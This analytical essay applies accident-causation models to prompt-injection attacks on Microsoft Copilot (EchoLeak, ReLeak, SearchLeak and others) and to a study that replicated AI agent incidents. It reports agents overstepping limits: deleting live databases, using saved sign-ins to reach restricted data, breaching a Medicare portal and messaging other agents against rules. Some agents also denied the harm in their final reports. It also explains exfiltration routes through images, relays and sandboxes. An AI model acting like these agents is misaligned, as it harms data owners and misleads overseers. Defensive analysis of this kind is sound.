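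The figure of 40 assumes that attackers can tell which defence stopped them, and that a change that gets past the third defence does not undo the one that got past the first. Both assumptions favour the attacker, and most real attackers probably fall somewhere between the two extremes. A developer can make the search harder by limiting attempts and not revealing which safeguard refused an input, but this helps less if the attacker can practise in private. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, studied an encrypted controller for electric motors and noted that attackers might buy one and examine it in a lab. An attacker with their own Copilot account would have a similar advantage.

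### When defences miss the same attacks

Independence between the defences is also a strong assumption. If three of the four miss exactly the same inputs, they work as a single defence. If the fourth is still independent of them, the combined miss rate rises to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100, and even an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts would need only 100 tries on average.

Real defences usually overlap in part. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give a formula for two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for hostile activity:

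P(both miss) = Q₁Q₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Q₁ and Q₂ are the detectors' average miss rates, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their chances of missing a particular attack. The last term, the covariance, is positive when attacks that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other, zero when their difficulties are unrelated, and negative when attacks that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Two detectors can therefore work poorly together even if each is the best available on its own.

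A made-up example with two detectors shows how large the covariance can be. Nine attacks in ten are easy to detect, and each detector misses 5 percent of them. The rest are hard, and each detector misses 55 percent of those. Each detector's overall miss rate is therefore 10 percent. But even if their misses are independent for any given attack, 3.25 percent of all attacks get past both, instead of the 1 percent that multiplying the overall rates suggests. If an attacker sends only hard attacks, about 30 percent get past both. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately on each type of attack, because attackers control the mix.

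In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often safeguards that check an AI agent's planned actions miss the same ones, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 percent of these actions. Both missed the same 5.2 percent, compared with about 1.1 percent if their misses had been independent. Fixed rules alone missed 13.4 percent, but only 1.3 percent got past both the rules and one judge, close to the 1.4 percent that independence predicts. Yang found no clear advantage in using judges from different companies. Adding more rules reduced the rule set's misses but caught none of the actions that any three judges had all let through.

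Combining different kinds of safeguard therefore seems more useful than adding another judge. But no attacker adapted to the safeguards in Yang's test, and the rules missed 52.9 percent of the harmful actions in an area they were not written for. Yang also notes that adaptive attacks have defeated published defences against prompt injection.

How much redundancy helps depends on the threat. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find websites and can keep working as a service if at least one survives. Fires at separate sites are nearly independent, so the chance that they destroy all 13 is tiny. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each server needs about 13 times as much effort to break into all of them as to break into one, but an attacker who finds a flaw they all share needs hardly any extra effort. Cowan's warning is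 therefore correct for shared flaws but too pessimistic for separate passwords.

### A path built one defence at a time

EchoLeak is closer to the case of 40 tries than to the case of 10,000. The researchers had to get past a classifier, a link filter and a list of approved domains, but not all at once. Reddy and Gujral draw the one-click and zero-click versions as branches of one attack. The one-click version already got past the classifier and the link filter, so the researchers could build on it while they looked for a way past the list of approved domains.

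No published account gives the number of attempts, so nobody can check the arithmetic against the case. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's safeguards failed under "modest adversarial pressure". That understates the effort of a specialist team that worked for roughly three months, although three months is not long for an attack on a product with thousands of business customers.

EchoLeak shows that an attacker can defeat quite different defences by working on them one after another. The three safeguards it bypassed examined different things, so it is not a good example of defences with the same blind spot.

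The link filter's gap stayed open until Microsoft repaired it, so giving the filter a miss rate of 10 percent would also be misleading. The percentage would mostly reflect how often one form of link appeared in Copilot's answers. The attack needed only an email that exploited all the gaps together. Ordinary correspondence would almost never have included one, but the researchers wrote one on purpose.

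The first success also makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish new intrusions from repeated ones because intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until somebody closes it. If criminals had found EchoLeak first, they could have repeated a theft within minutes, even if the first one had taken months.

### Counting weaknesses, trusting quiet and making repairs

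Reason assumed that more latent failures make an accident more likely, which is plausible when triggers arrive by chance. But an attacker needs only one complete path, so a count of weaknesses that ignores how they connect is a poor guide to how likely an attack is to succeed. An assistant with thirty weaknesses may leak nothing if it has no way to send data out, while one with four may leak easily if those four connect. The number still matters somewhat, because a complete path is more likely to exist among many weaknesses and may take less time to find.

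A long period without incidents is also weaker evidence of safety when an attacker is searching for weaknesses. Reason warned in 1990 that feedback about safety is "often deceptive", even without an attacker. If 10,000 independent inputs cause no leak, we can be 95 percent confident that the true leak rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided that future inputs resemble past ones. An attacker's email is unlikely to meet that condition. A year of ordinary office mail without incidents shows that Copilot handles such mail safely, but it is little evidence of how Copilot would handle an email that someone has spent months designing.

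A period without incidents is better evidence that a system is secure if capable people have been trying to break it. Gashi and colleagues count the attempts an attacker needs to succeed and treat this "adversary effort" as the counterpart of time to failure in reliability engineering. By that measure, a month in which skilled testers try hard and fail can be more reassuring than several years in which nobody is known to have tried. The testers' failure is still evidence only about attackers with similar skills and resources.

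Repairs also affect attacks and accidents differently. Suppose a system has two paths to a leak, and accidents are equally likely to follow either. Closing one path halves the number of accidents, but an attacker can switch to the other. If the first path takes an attacker 40 tries on average and the second takes 60, closing the first adds only 20 tries. That may be enough to make some attackers give up or, as Gashi and colleagues note, move to a different target, which helps the system's owner but not the next victim. A repair at a point every path must pass through leaves the attacker fewer options.

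Some protections against accidents even give an attacker more places to break in. The motor controller that Gashi and colleagues studied receives each sensor reading through three channels and takes a majority vote, so it can tolerate the failure of one. But if the readings are confidential, an eavesdropper needs to break into only one channel, so adding a fourth could make the readings easier to intercept while making the controller more reliable.

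### Do safety models apply to security at all?

Some security writers conclude that safety and cybersecurity have too little in common to use the same models. Venture in Security's *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common* criticizes a popular comparison with seatbelts. A seatbelt deals with a stable problem, because the physics of a crash is the same everywhere and "gravity doesn't learn", whereas attackers learn and look for gaps in whatever defenders install. The essay argues that a security control often leads to a new kind of attack, while wearing a seatbelt does not create a new kind of crash. Engineers can therefore bring accidents down towards zero by removing one cause after another, but security teams cannot expect the same. The essay adds that standard equipment, which made cars safer, can make companies less secure, because a single flaw in a network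 device exposes all of the thousands of companies that rely on it.

This is a strong argument against treating security as a problem engineers can solve once. It is weaker against Reason, because seatbelts are an unusually simple case and the accidents he studied involve people, who also adapt. Reason wrote that a significant number of accidents happen because operators disable defences, knowingly or not, for reasons that seem sensible at the time. The test plan at Chernobyl required the operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system. Later, as they struggled to control an unstable reactor, they removed its remaining defences. The operators opened several of the holes for the sake of one test, so the holes did not line up purely by chance. Unlike attackers, the operators did not want the harm, and would presumably have stopped if they had understood the danger.

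The essay also begins with an observation that weakens its case. Dug Song, who founded Duo Security, told its author that a plane crashes in the same way only once or twice, whereas organisations suffer the same kind of breach repeatedly. If Song is right, many attackers succeed without learning anything new. Reason would expect such repeated breaches when an organisation corrects one failure token and leaves the failure type in place.

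Defenders of a single model for accidents and attacks reply that intent changes how likely a path to failure is, but not the conditions it needs. The EchoLeak email needed a gap in the link filter and a usable approved domain, whatever its sender wanted. Precautions can also work regardless of intent. A mechanical limit on the speed of Iran's centrifuges could have protected them from a faulty sensor as well as from Stuxnet.

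Littlewood and Strigini add that probability applies to attacks even though they are deliberate. They compare the dispute with an earlier one about software. Engineers called software failures "systematic" because a bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Probability still applied because nobody knew when those conditions would next occur, though some engineers had concluded otherwise. Similarly, a system's owner cannot know when the next deliberate attack will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini concede that past data are almost useless for predicting a single attack by a hostile government. A probability in that case is someone's judgement, which can still help to compare two designs.

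The reply is right about the conditions for any particular path, so investigators can still use Reason's method to list them, but it doesn't settle which conditions to deal with first. A safety engineer could reasonably ignore a path that requires an email with several unusual features, since chance might not produce one in centuries. But an attacker might choose that path because nobody is guarding it. Assuming a "dangerous world", as Brostoff and Sasse proposed, is a reason to take such paths seriously but doesn't help rank them.

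Attackers can also create the conditions they need. Gashi and colleagues consider flaws that someone plants in a product's supply chain for later use. They also describe a stealthier attack, in which an adversary corrupts one of the controller's three channels and waits for another to fail by accident, though they expect routine checks to catch it. The corrupted channel would lie dormant, like an attacker's email waiting in a mailbox, but it would not be a latent condition. An investigator might still trace the adversary's opportunity to a design or management decision, such as a failure to check suppliers or protect the cables.

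## Testing causes by removing them one at a time

An investigator can test a suspected cause by asking what would have happened without it. If the harm would not have occurred, the factor was a necessary cause. The ATSB's standard for a contributing factor and Hopkins's defence of Reason's model both use versions of this counterfactual test.

Two factors in EchoLeak were the attacker's email and the browser's automatic loading of images. Either could have been missing, which gives four cases:

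| | Images load automatically | Images do not load automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Attack present | Data leak without a click | No leak without a click |
| Attack absent | No leak | No leak |

Without the email, Copilot would have had no hostile instruction to follow. With the email but no automatic loading, the data would have stayed in Copilot's answer unless the user clicked a link. Both factors pass the test, so an investigator cannot use it alone to pick one as the cause. Comparing the sizes of their effects doesn't help, because removing either factor prevents the whole leak. Each would account for 100 percent of it, and the two together for 200 percent. The table is inferred from Ravia's description of the attack, not from an experiment.

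The answer also depends on how the investigator describes the harm. If the harm is any leak, including one that requires a click, image loading may fail the test, because the one-click version of the attack would still have worked without image loading on a user who clicked.

A factor can also fail the test because another factor would have produced the same result. Fadilpašić reported in December 2026 on ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks on Copilot that the security company Cato built. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, and Microsoft closed the three paths on different dates between September and November. Suppose an attacker had tried two of these routes in a single email. Blocking either would have left the other open, so neither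 would count as necessary, even though the data left by at least one of them. An investigator would have to remove both at once to see that they mattered.

### Rebuilding an incident with one thing missing

Wang and colleagues ran the counterfactual test as an experiment. They treated each published incident report as a claim about what caused the incident and had AI agents build two offline copies of the situation, one with the reported cause and a matched control without it.

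In one of their examples, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 although the user had forbidden any changes. According to the report, the cause was that development work and the live site shared a database. In the replication, a user asks an agent to repair a broken search. The project's tests recreate a table in the shared database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair, as programmers normally do, wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

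For a given model, the effect of the blamed factor is

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(not H)]

Here h is the harm and H is the blamed factor, which Wang and colleagues call the hazard, in their own sense of the word. The first term is the probability of harm when the experimenter adds the factor, and the second is the probability when the experimenter removes it. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the factor rather than just observing it. Companies that share a database between development and live use may be careless in other ways too, so comparing them with other companies would not isolate the effect of sharing the database.

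A replication has to meet five conditions. Three of them make the difference a fair estimate:

- Some way of behaving must cause the harm when the factor is present.
- No way of behaving may cause it when the factor is absent.
- The two copies must not differ in anything else.

The other two conditions connect the replication to the original incident. An ordinary way of doing the task has to lead the agent to the blamed factor, and every element has to come from the report or a primary source, with neutral defaults for details that neither provides. Code checked the first three conditions, partly by running a scripted reckless agent and a scripted careful one through both copies. A model from a different company than the builder's reviewed whether the path to the blamed factor was natural.

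Because of the second condition, even a reckless agent cannot do the harm in a properly built control, so a control rate near zero mostly confirms that the builders made the control correctly. The experiment's main finding is how often a model does the harm when it can.

### How often models repeated the mistake

Searches found 253 incidents. Checking them against primary sources confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, while 2 conflicted with their sources and 7 remained unconfirmed. Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 qualified for replication because an action the agent chose had caused the harm and the incident could be rebuilt without training a model. Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 of these incidents and ran five models three times in each condition. Code checked files, sent mail and network logs to determine whether harm had occurred, because agents' own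 reports are unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

The models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of incident sessions and in at most 1 percent of control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, did so in 64 of 357 incident sessions and 1 of 549 control sessions, a difference of about 18 percentage points. The blamed factors were therefore nearly necessary for harm, as the design required, but far from sufficient.

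| Model | Injected instructions (43 replications) | No attacker (48) | All (108) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 26% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 31% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 29% | 33% |

Every model did more harm without an attacker than under prompt injection, though for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the gap is one point. Across all 60 replications with an attacker, however, three of the five models did more harm than in those without one, so the prompt injection results don't show that attackers matter less than accidents. Much of the harm with an attacker came from malicious or altered tools that the user had asked the agent to install. These tools led to harm in 49 to 73 percent of sessions.

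The low rates for injection also need careful interpretation. Twelve replications of published exploits against real products led to harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. But the injected text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with suitable logs, so about a third of those sessions did not test how the model responds to it.

EchoLeak was one of the twelve, and no model reproduced it, even in later attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the injected request as an attack and refused. These failed reproductions don't cast much doubt on the original finding, which Microsoft acknowledged, because the models were different and an offline copy may lack something the real product had. Also, when a replication produces no harm in 15 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 20 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

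Wang and colleagues reproduced the reported harm in 89 percent of replications, but this figure covers more than the five main models. At least one of the five caused harm in 57 replications, or 53 percent. Another 23 replications produced harm when older or weaker models ran them unchanged, and 16 did so in later rounds, after changes such as allowing more turns.

Differences between replications explained 75 percent of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2 percent. This fits Reason's emphasis on the situation, but the five models were all fairly recent. If 23 replications were harmless with these models and harmful with older ones, differences between models would probably have explained more of the variation in a test with a wider range of models. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12 percent of incident sessions on the 63 replications it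 could run, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the five models on the same replications.

All these sessions were simulations that used invented data and the same program to run the agents. As a check, Wang and colleagues ran ten replications in two commercial coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, a rate close to that of the same models in the simulation. All ten replications came from the group of cases on destructive actions, so nobody has run this check for the prompt injections.

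Individual results are also less reliable than the totals. When a second model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the overall rates of harmful sessions nearly matched, at 11 out of 30 and 11 out of 33. But the two versions agreed in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident repeated.

### Removing the attack or changing a condition

In a replication of a prompt injection, the control replaces the attacker's text with neutral text of the same length in the same place, but the assistant keeps its access to private data and its ways of sending data out. This compares the two cases in the left-hand column of the EchoLeak table, so it tests the trigger. In the Replit replication, the control removes the shared database, which is a latent condition. The same formula therefore measures the effect of a trigger in one replication and of a latent condition in the other, depending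 on the cause given in the original report. A large effect for injected text is not evidence that the weaknesses behind the leak mattered less.

#### Four exploits that needed an image

Testing a latent condition requires keeping the attack the same and changing the condition. Wang and colleagues did this partly by accident while replicating published exploits. At first, 11 of the replications failed and needed some missing detail of the product. In four of these, the reports had not mentioned that the product displayed an image from the agent's answer, which sent out the data without a click. After builders supplied the missing details, 8 of the 11 produced harm.

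This suggests that displaying images was necessary in at least some of the exploits, as the EchoLeak table implies. It is not a controlled comparison, because the later rounds also involved older models and the paper does not give separate results for the four. The source of the details is also unclear. The study's rules allowed builders to restore only details stated in a report, but Wang and colleagues describe these as details that reports left out.

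An investigator who knew only the published report of such an exploit might have blamed the injected text and never listed image display as a possible cause. Reports also rarely mention the product's system prompt, the earlier conversation or the model's version, any of which could be a latent condition.

#### Runs with a defence

About half of the replications also ran with defences taken from the incident reports or from vendors' repairs. These runs leave the attack or other danger in place and change a condition around it. Wang and colleagues then wrote adaptive variants of some, in which the same harm was available in a slightly different form. Adding up their results for the five models gives these totals:

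| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions with an adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |

Checks on tools worked well until the form of the action changed. In one case, a check scanned an agent's outgoing messages for account balances, so a variant of the attack requested the balances as an attachment, which the check did not scan. Copilot's link filter had a similar gap. Data-flow tracking is less sensitive to such changes because it follows the transferred data rather than the wording of the request.

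The zero for confirmation is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulated user approved exactly the actions the task had asked for, which real people who click through dozens of requests a day may not do. Only about nine replications seem to have used this defence, judging by the number of sessions. Many replications also did no harm even without a defence, so some of the harmless sessions in every row would probably have been harmless anyway.

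A better test of a single condition used an attack based on a flaw in the code editor Cursor, in which somebody changes the description of an agent's tool after the user has approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the system recognised approved tools by name, and in none of 16 when it compared a digital fingerprint of the description at each call. The attack was the same in both cases, so the difference measures the effect of recognising tools by name, which is a latent condition.

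Nobody has published a test like this for each of EchoLeak's conditions, but it would be quite feasible. Four factors, each present or absent, make 16 combinations. Running each combination 15 times would take 240 sessions, compared with 6,439 in Wang and colleagues' main runs. Testing every combination would also reveal factors that can substitute for one another, which an experimenter would miss by removing only one at a time.

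### Several causes in one session

Wang and colleagues also looked for causes within single sessions. For 208 harmful sessions, they went back to the step where the harm began and had the same model decide again what to do, five times with nothing changed and five times with each edit. The edits included removing the attacker's text, removing the task's request for that step, and adding a warning. An edit counted as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not.

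At least one edit passed in 118 sessions, and two or more passed in 62 of these. In those 62 sessions, any one of several changes would probably have led the model to avoid the harm, much as in the EchoLeak table. In some of them, the two edits may have been earlier and later versions of the same warning, so the number of sessions with separate causes could be smaller than 62.

The other 90 sessions may still have had a cause. Wang and colleagues also required that the 95 percent confidence intervals before and after the edit not overlap. With five repeats of each, this happens only if harm occurs in all five before the edit and none after it, so the test would miss many weaker causes.

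Removing the attacker's text halved the harm in 13 sessions. More often, the task itself included the harmful step (63 sessions) or the agent had never seen the danger (53). In 42 sessions, mostly with Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a warning right before the step made too little difference to stop the model.

A separate set of runs tested warnings over whole sessions, using replications in which each model had usually done harm. A note after each tool output, stating both the danger and its consequence, reduced harm for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 1 session in 40. Other models still did harm in up to 62 percent of sessions. With a neutral note of the same length, the harm rate stayed between 83 and 98 percent. Most of these replications had no attacker, so the result may not carry over to an email written to mislead the model.

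### Leaks without an attacker

Of the 72 incidents that did harm outside a test, 62 had no attacker. Language models assigned these labels. An author reviewed 30 of the catalogue's incidents and agreed with every label, but had apparently seen the labels beforehand. A second model disagreed about the attacker in six of the 72 incidents. Even if all six had been wrongly labelled as having no attacker, 56 incidents without one would remain.

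Of the 72 incidents, 32 caused data loss, the most common harm, and 10 disclosed data. Some disclosures share conditions with EchoLeak. In one incident, coding agents used employees' accounts to publish internal screenshots in public code repositories. The agents had access to private material and could publish it without approval, which are two of the three conditions that Willison lists for data theft. The third, exposure to untrusted content, played no known part.

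The tendency to follow outside text can do harm even without an attacker. In 21 of the 208 harmful sessions, removing third-party text halved the harm, although nobody had intended any. Some of that text may have misinformed the model rather than instructed it, so these sessions may not all be accidental prompt injections. They still suggest that keeping outside text from steering an agent would prevent some accidents as well as attacks.

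In July 2026, agents from OpenAI's own security evaluations reached internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being directed to. One of them opened a message board and used it to ask other agents for help with an impossible task. Wang and colleagues recreated this first step with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a line in a configuration file listed the board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. With only that line changed, to list a read-only copy of a site instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. In another version, 39 of 50 agents posted despite a rule against messaging other agents. The replication did not cover the break-in, because that depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems.

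#### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, got into a portal for Australian Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. In Wang and colleagues' replication, the browser held a saved sign-in, and the five models used it to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 incident sessions and in none of the 30 control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna also entered the area in 21 of 30 further runs, so the result was not due to chance from running each model only three times.

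However, the real agent seems to have got in another way. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told the Australian agency that its model had found how to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without a private account or password. Martin's earlier article, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (2026), suggested that the agent might not have needed to hack anything, because archived code from the portal sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no login. Three days later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledged that its models had accessed government sites in unauthorised ways.

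The email is the better evidence, because OpenAI had the agent's records and little reason to exaggerate its own model's misconduct. The two accounts may be compatible, if the agent used the guest entrance to reach the weak interface, but neither mentions a saved sign-in. The replication is therefore good evidence that models will use access their task did not call for, but little evidence of what caused this breach. It does not meet Wang and colleagues' own condition of fidelity to the report, so it tests a different claim.

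If the email is right, the portal's server ran a stranger's text as a command, a latent condition that a criminal could have used as easily as the agent did. Prompt injection relies on the same confusion of text with commands, though here the AI sent the text rather than reading it. The label "no attacker" depends on the point of view. For OpenAI, this was an agent that overstepped a research task, but for the Australian agency, it was an intruder on its server.

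#### Copilot and the confidential emails

Early in 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails that users had labelled confidential, although their organisations had set a policy to keep such emails from it. A mistake in Microsoft's code had stopped the policy from working in the Sent Items and Drafts folders (Office365ITPros, *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, 2026). Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

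This was a smaller exposure than EchoLeak. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, which is plausible because the emails were in the folders of the people who wrote them. An employee's ordinary question triggered the exposure, and no data left the organisation.

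The coding mistake was still a latent condition that could have mattered in an attack. An organisation might reasonably have relied on the policy to limit what a planted instruction could reach. If an email like Aim Security's had got through in January, it could have directed Copilot to confidential messages that the policy was supposed to keep out of the model's input. No such attack is known, and the email would still have needed a way to send the data out. It is also unclear how long the weakness had existed. Office365ITPros asks whether the mistake had always been in the code or was introduced by a later change, and notes that the policy would have been easy to test on the Sent Items folder.

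Excessive permissions connect accidents and attacks more directly. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job will end in February. Copilot shows people only what they have permission to open, but many employees can open far more than anyone intended because of public links and groups that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft calls this one of the most common risks for companies introducing Copilot.

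Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells tools for controlling AI agents, told John that he had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it. He has a product to sell, and the article gives no count, but his explanation is convincing. Sensitive files used to be hard to find, which protected them even when the permissions were wrong, and an assistant can search them all in seconds. If an attacker's email reached such an employee's Copilot, it could direct Copilot to the same files.

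## What each classification leads people to repair

When Copilot shows an employee a plan for layoffs, the employer has to correct its permissions, because there is no attacker to block. After an attack such as EchoLeak there are more options, and the choice depends partly on what people see as the cause. Those who see the attacker's email as the failure will try to block similar emails, while those who blame Copilot for obeying it will want to retrain the model. Those who blame the conditions will limit what Copilot reads, close the ways data can leave, or stop outsiders' text from steering its actions. Those who blame Microsoft's managers will ask for stricter rules on when the company may release a product.

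For EchoLeak, the repairs compare as follows:

| What people blame | Repair | Attacks stopped | Cost | How to check success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's email | Block messages that resemble it | Copies and close variants | Low, with some false alarms | Resend the original and reworded versions, and count the harmless mail blocked |
| Copilot's compliance | Train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text | Many planted instructions, but not all | Training, testing, and some wanted instructions ignored | Let skilled attackers adapt to the new model, and test its ordinary work too |
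| Outsiders' text in the model's input | Leave outside email out of answers about internal matters | Attacks by outside email, but not through a colleague's account | Poorer answers about customers and suppliers | Send a harmless email with a unique phrase and confirm that the model never receives it |
| Open ways out | Block outside images and approved services that fetch outside addresses | Leaks through images, whatever the email's wording | Missing pictures and previews | Put a dummy secret in a test account and watch for requests that carry it out |
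| Outsiders' text steering actions | Plan the actions before reading the text | Attacks that need the text to add an action | Fewer finished tasks and more computing | Plant instructions and confirm that the planned actions stay the same |
| The decision to release | Require new features to pass tests like these first | Possibly whole types of flaw, including in later features | Delays | Count flaws of known types that reach customers over several years |

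The entries are inferences from Ravia's account of the attack, because Microsoft has said little about its own repair.

An engineer can check the first repair in an afternoon by sending the email again. The last repair takes years to check, and a fall in reported flaws might only mean that researchers had moved on to another product. Blocking one email proves little about whether the repair would stop others, but companies may still favour the narrowest repair because its result is quick and clear, much as the executives Reason described favoured production.

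Retraining is easy to misjudge if the tests contain only attacks. A model that ignored every instruction in every document would pass them, but it would not help a user who asks it to act on a landlord's notice.

Who makes the repair also matters. A customer cannot retrain Copilot or change Microsoft's list of approved domains, but it can filter its own incoming mail and tighten its permissions. It may describe the attack as an email problem only because it controls its email.

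### Four later flaws in Copilot

The four sets of flaws that researchers have disclosed in Microsoft's assistants since EchoLeak provide a rough test of Reason's warning against "tokenism", or preventing one unsafe act at a time. They affect different products, which share the Copilot name but may share little code.

| | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch | ReLeak (three attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
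| Product | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| How the attacker's text arrives | Link that the user clicks | Link that the user clicks | Link that the user clicks | Email that Copilot retrieves |
| How data leave | Copilot fetches a web page | Browser loads an image through Bing | Copilot fetches a web page | Image through Bing, generated file, or code |
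| Repaired | January 2026 | By June 2026 | August 2026 | September to November 2026 |

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a link to Microsoft's own site that carried a request in its address. Copilot ran the request as if the user had typed it. A safeguard was supposed to keep private data out of the web addresses that Copilot fetched, but it covered only the first fetch, so repeating the request got around it. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, each based on Copilot's last answer. Varonis suspects Microsoft limited the safeguard for speed, and says the flaw did not affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

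In June Varonis showed that a link of the same kind worked in Enterprise Search, which looks up an organisation's emails, meetings and files. According to its report *SearchLeak* (2026), Microsoft turned any image in an answer into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. The list of approved domains would have blocked the attacker's server, but it included Bing, whose image search fetches outside addresses on request. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, though its numerical score was only 6.5 out of 10 because the victim had to click.

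Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how researchers found a weakness in Copilot by asking it about itself. They asked why a link could not run a request automatically, and followed each refusal with another question. Copilot eventually mentioned an undocumented setting that made automatic requests possible. A link could then make Copilot search connected services such as Gmail and send what it found to an outside address. A separate weakness allowed a web page to write instructions into Copilot's long-term memory when the user asked for a summary of the page.

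*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), from the team that found EchoLeak and is now part of Cato, presents three attacks that need no click. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how each one got data out. In the first, Copilot put data in an image address, and Bing passed the data on when the browser loaded the image. In the second, Copilot saved an office document with the data in a link, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link. The third ran code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network access, and sent the data directly to an outside server.

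#### Which conditions returned

Two conditions from EchoLeak returned in ReLeak. An outsider's email again reached the model alongside private data and gave it instructions, and an approved Microsoft service (Teams in 2025, Bing in 2026) again passed data to an outside address. Ravia had warned in the original account that the same technique might work on other assistants, and it also worked again on Copilot.

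The best evidence for Reason's warning is that researchers found a second attack through Bing. Varonis published SearchLeak on 15 June and advised security teams to review every approved domain that fetches user-supplied addresses. Faisal dates Cato's reports to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, so researchers found the new route within about ten weeks of that advice. Microsoft closed it on 15 November. The two attacks may have used different functions of Bing, and Microsoft may have repaired SearchLeak at some other point, such as the late clean-up of images. In either case, the general weakness remained, because an approved service still relayed requests.

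Links that run requests also recurred, and two of the flaws were in the same product. Reprompt's link ran its request at once. By the time of CoSnitch, an ordinary link only filled in the chat box, and the attackers needed the undocumented setting to run the request. The Reprompt repair seems to have closed one way of running a request automatically and left another open. Microsoft already knew about the second flaw, because Varonis had reported CoSnitch in December 2025, a month before Microsoft repaired Reprompt. Microsoft did not repair CoSnitch until 18 August 2026.

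It is also unclear how Microsoft closed the second. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* speculates that the company told Copilot not to explain its safeguards. That alone would have been a poor repair, because anyone who already knew about the undocumented setting could still have used it.

Reprompt and SearchLeak share a less obvious condition, a safeguard that acted at only one moment. The safeguard in Reprompt checked the first request but not the second, and the one in SearchLeak cleaned up the finished answer but not the answer in progress. Two engineering teams could make such mistakes without sharing any code, so a company that finds this type of failure in one product can look for it in another.

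Parts of these attacks were new. Copilot's ability to create files and run code gave ReLeak two additional ways to get data out, neither of which EchoLeak had used. A perfect repair of EchoLeak's image route would have left both open. AIAIAI.FYI notes that Microsoft had documented the sandbox's block on outgoing traffic, so a customer could reasonably have relied on it, much as Atlassian's customers could have relied on the search setting in Rovo. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) described another escape from a Copilot sandbox that August. That attack began with a malicious document and let the attacker send Copilot one request after another. The two escapes may have exploited different weaknesses.

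#### What broader repairs would have stopped

The later flaws allowed six attacks, counting ReLeak as three. Blocking emails that resembled Aim Security's would probably have stopped none of them. Keeping outside email away from the model would have stopped the three ReLeak attacks but not the three that began with a link. Blocking outside images and relays would have stopped SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks. None of the technical repairs in the table would have stopped all six. The advice to "fix the conditions" is therefore too vague, because a company still has to decide which ones to fix.

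Varonis argues that every part of SearchLeak was necessary, and that without the link an attacker could not have put an image into Copilot's answer. That is true of the attack the researchers built, but ReLeak's email could do the same job as the link. If links were prevented from running requests, an attacker who got in another way could still use the same route to get data out.

A wider repair would require the user's approval before any part of the assistant contacts an outside address that the model has written. If it covered web fetches, images, files and code, it could have interrupted all six attacks. But users would see many more approval requests, and some would approve them without reading, which could undo much of the benefit.

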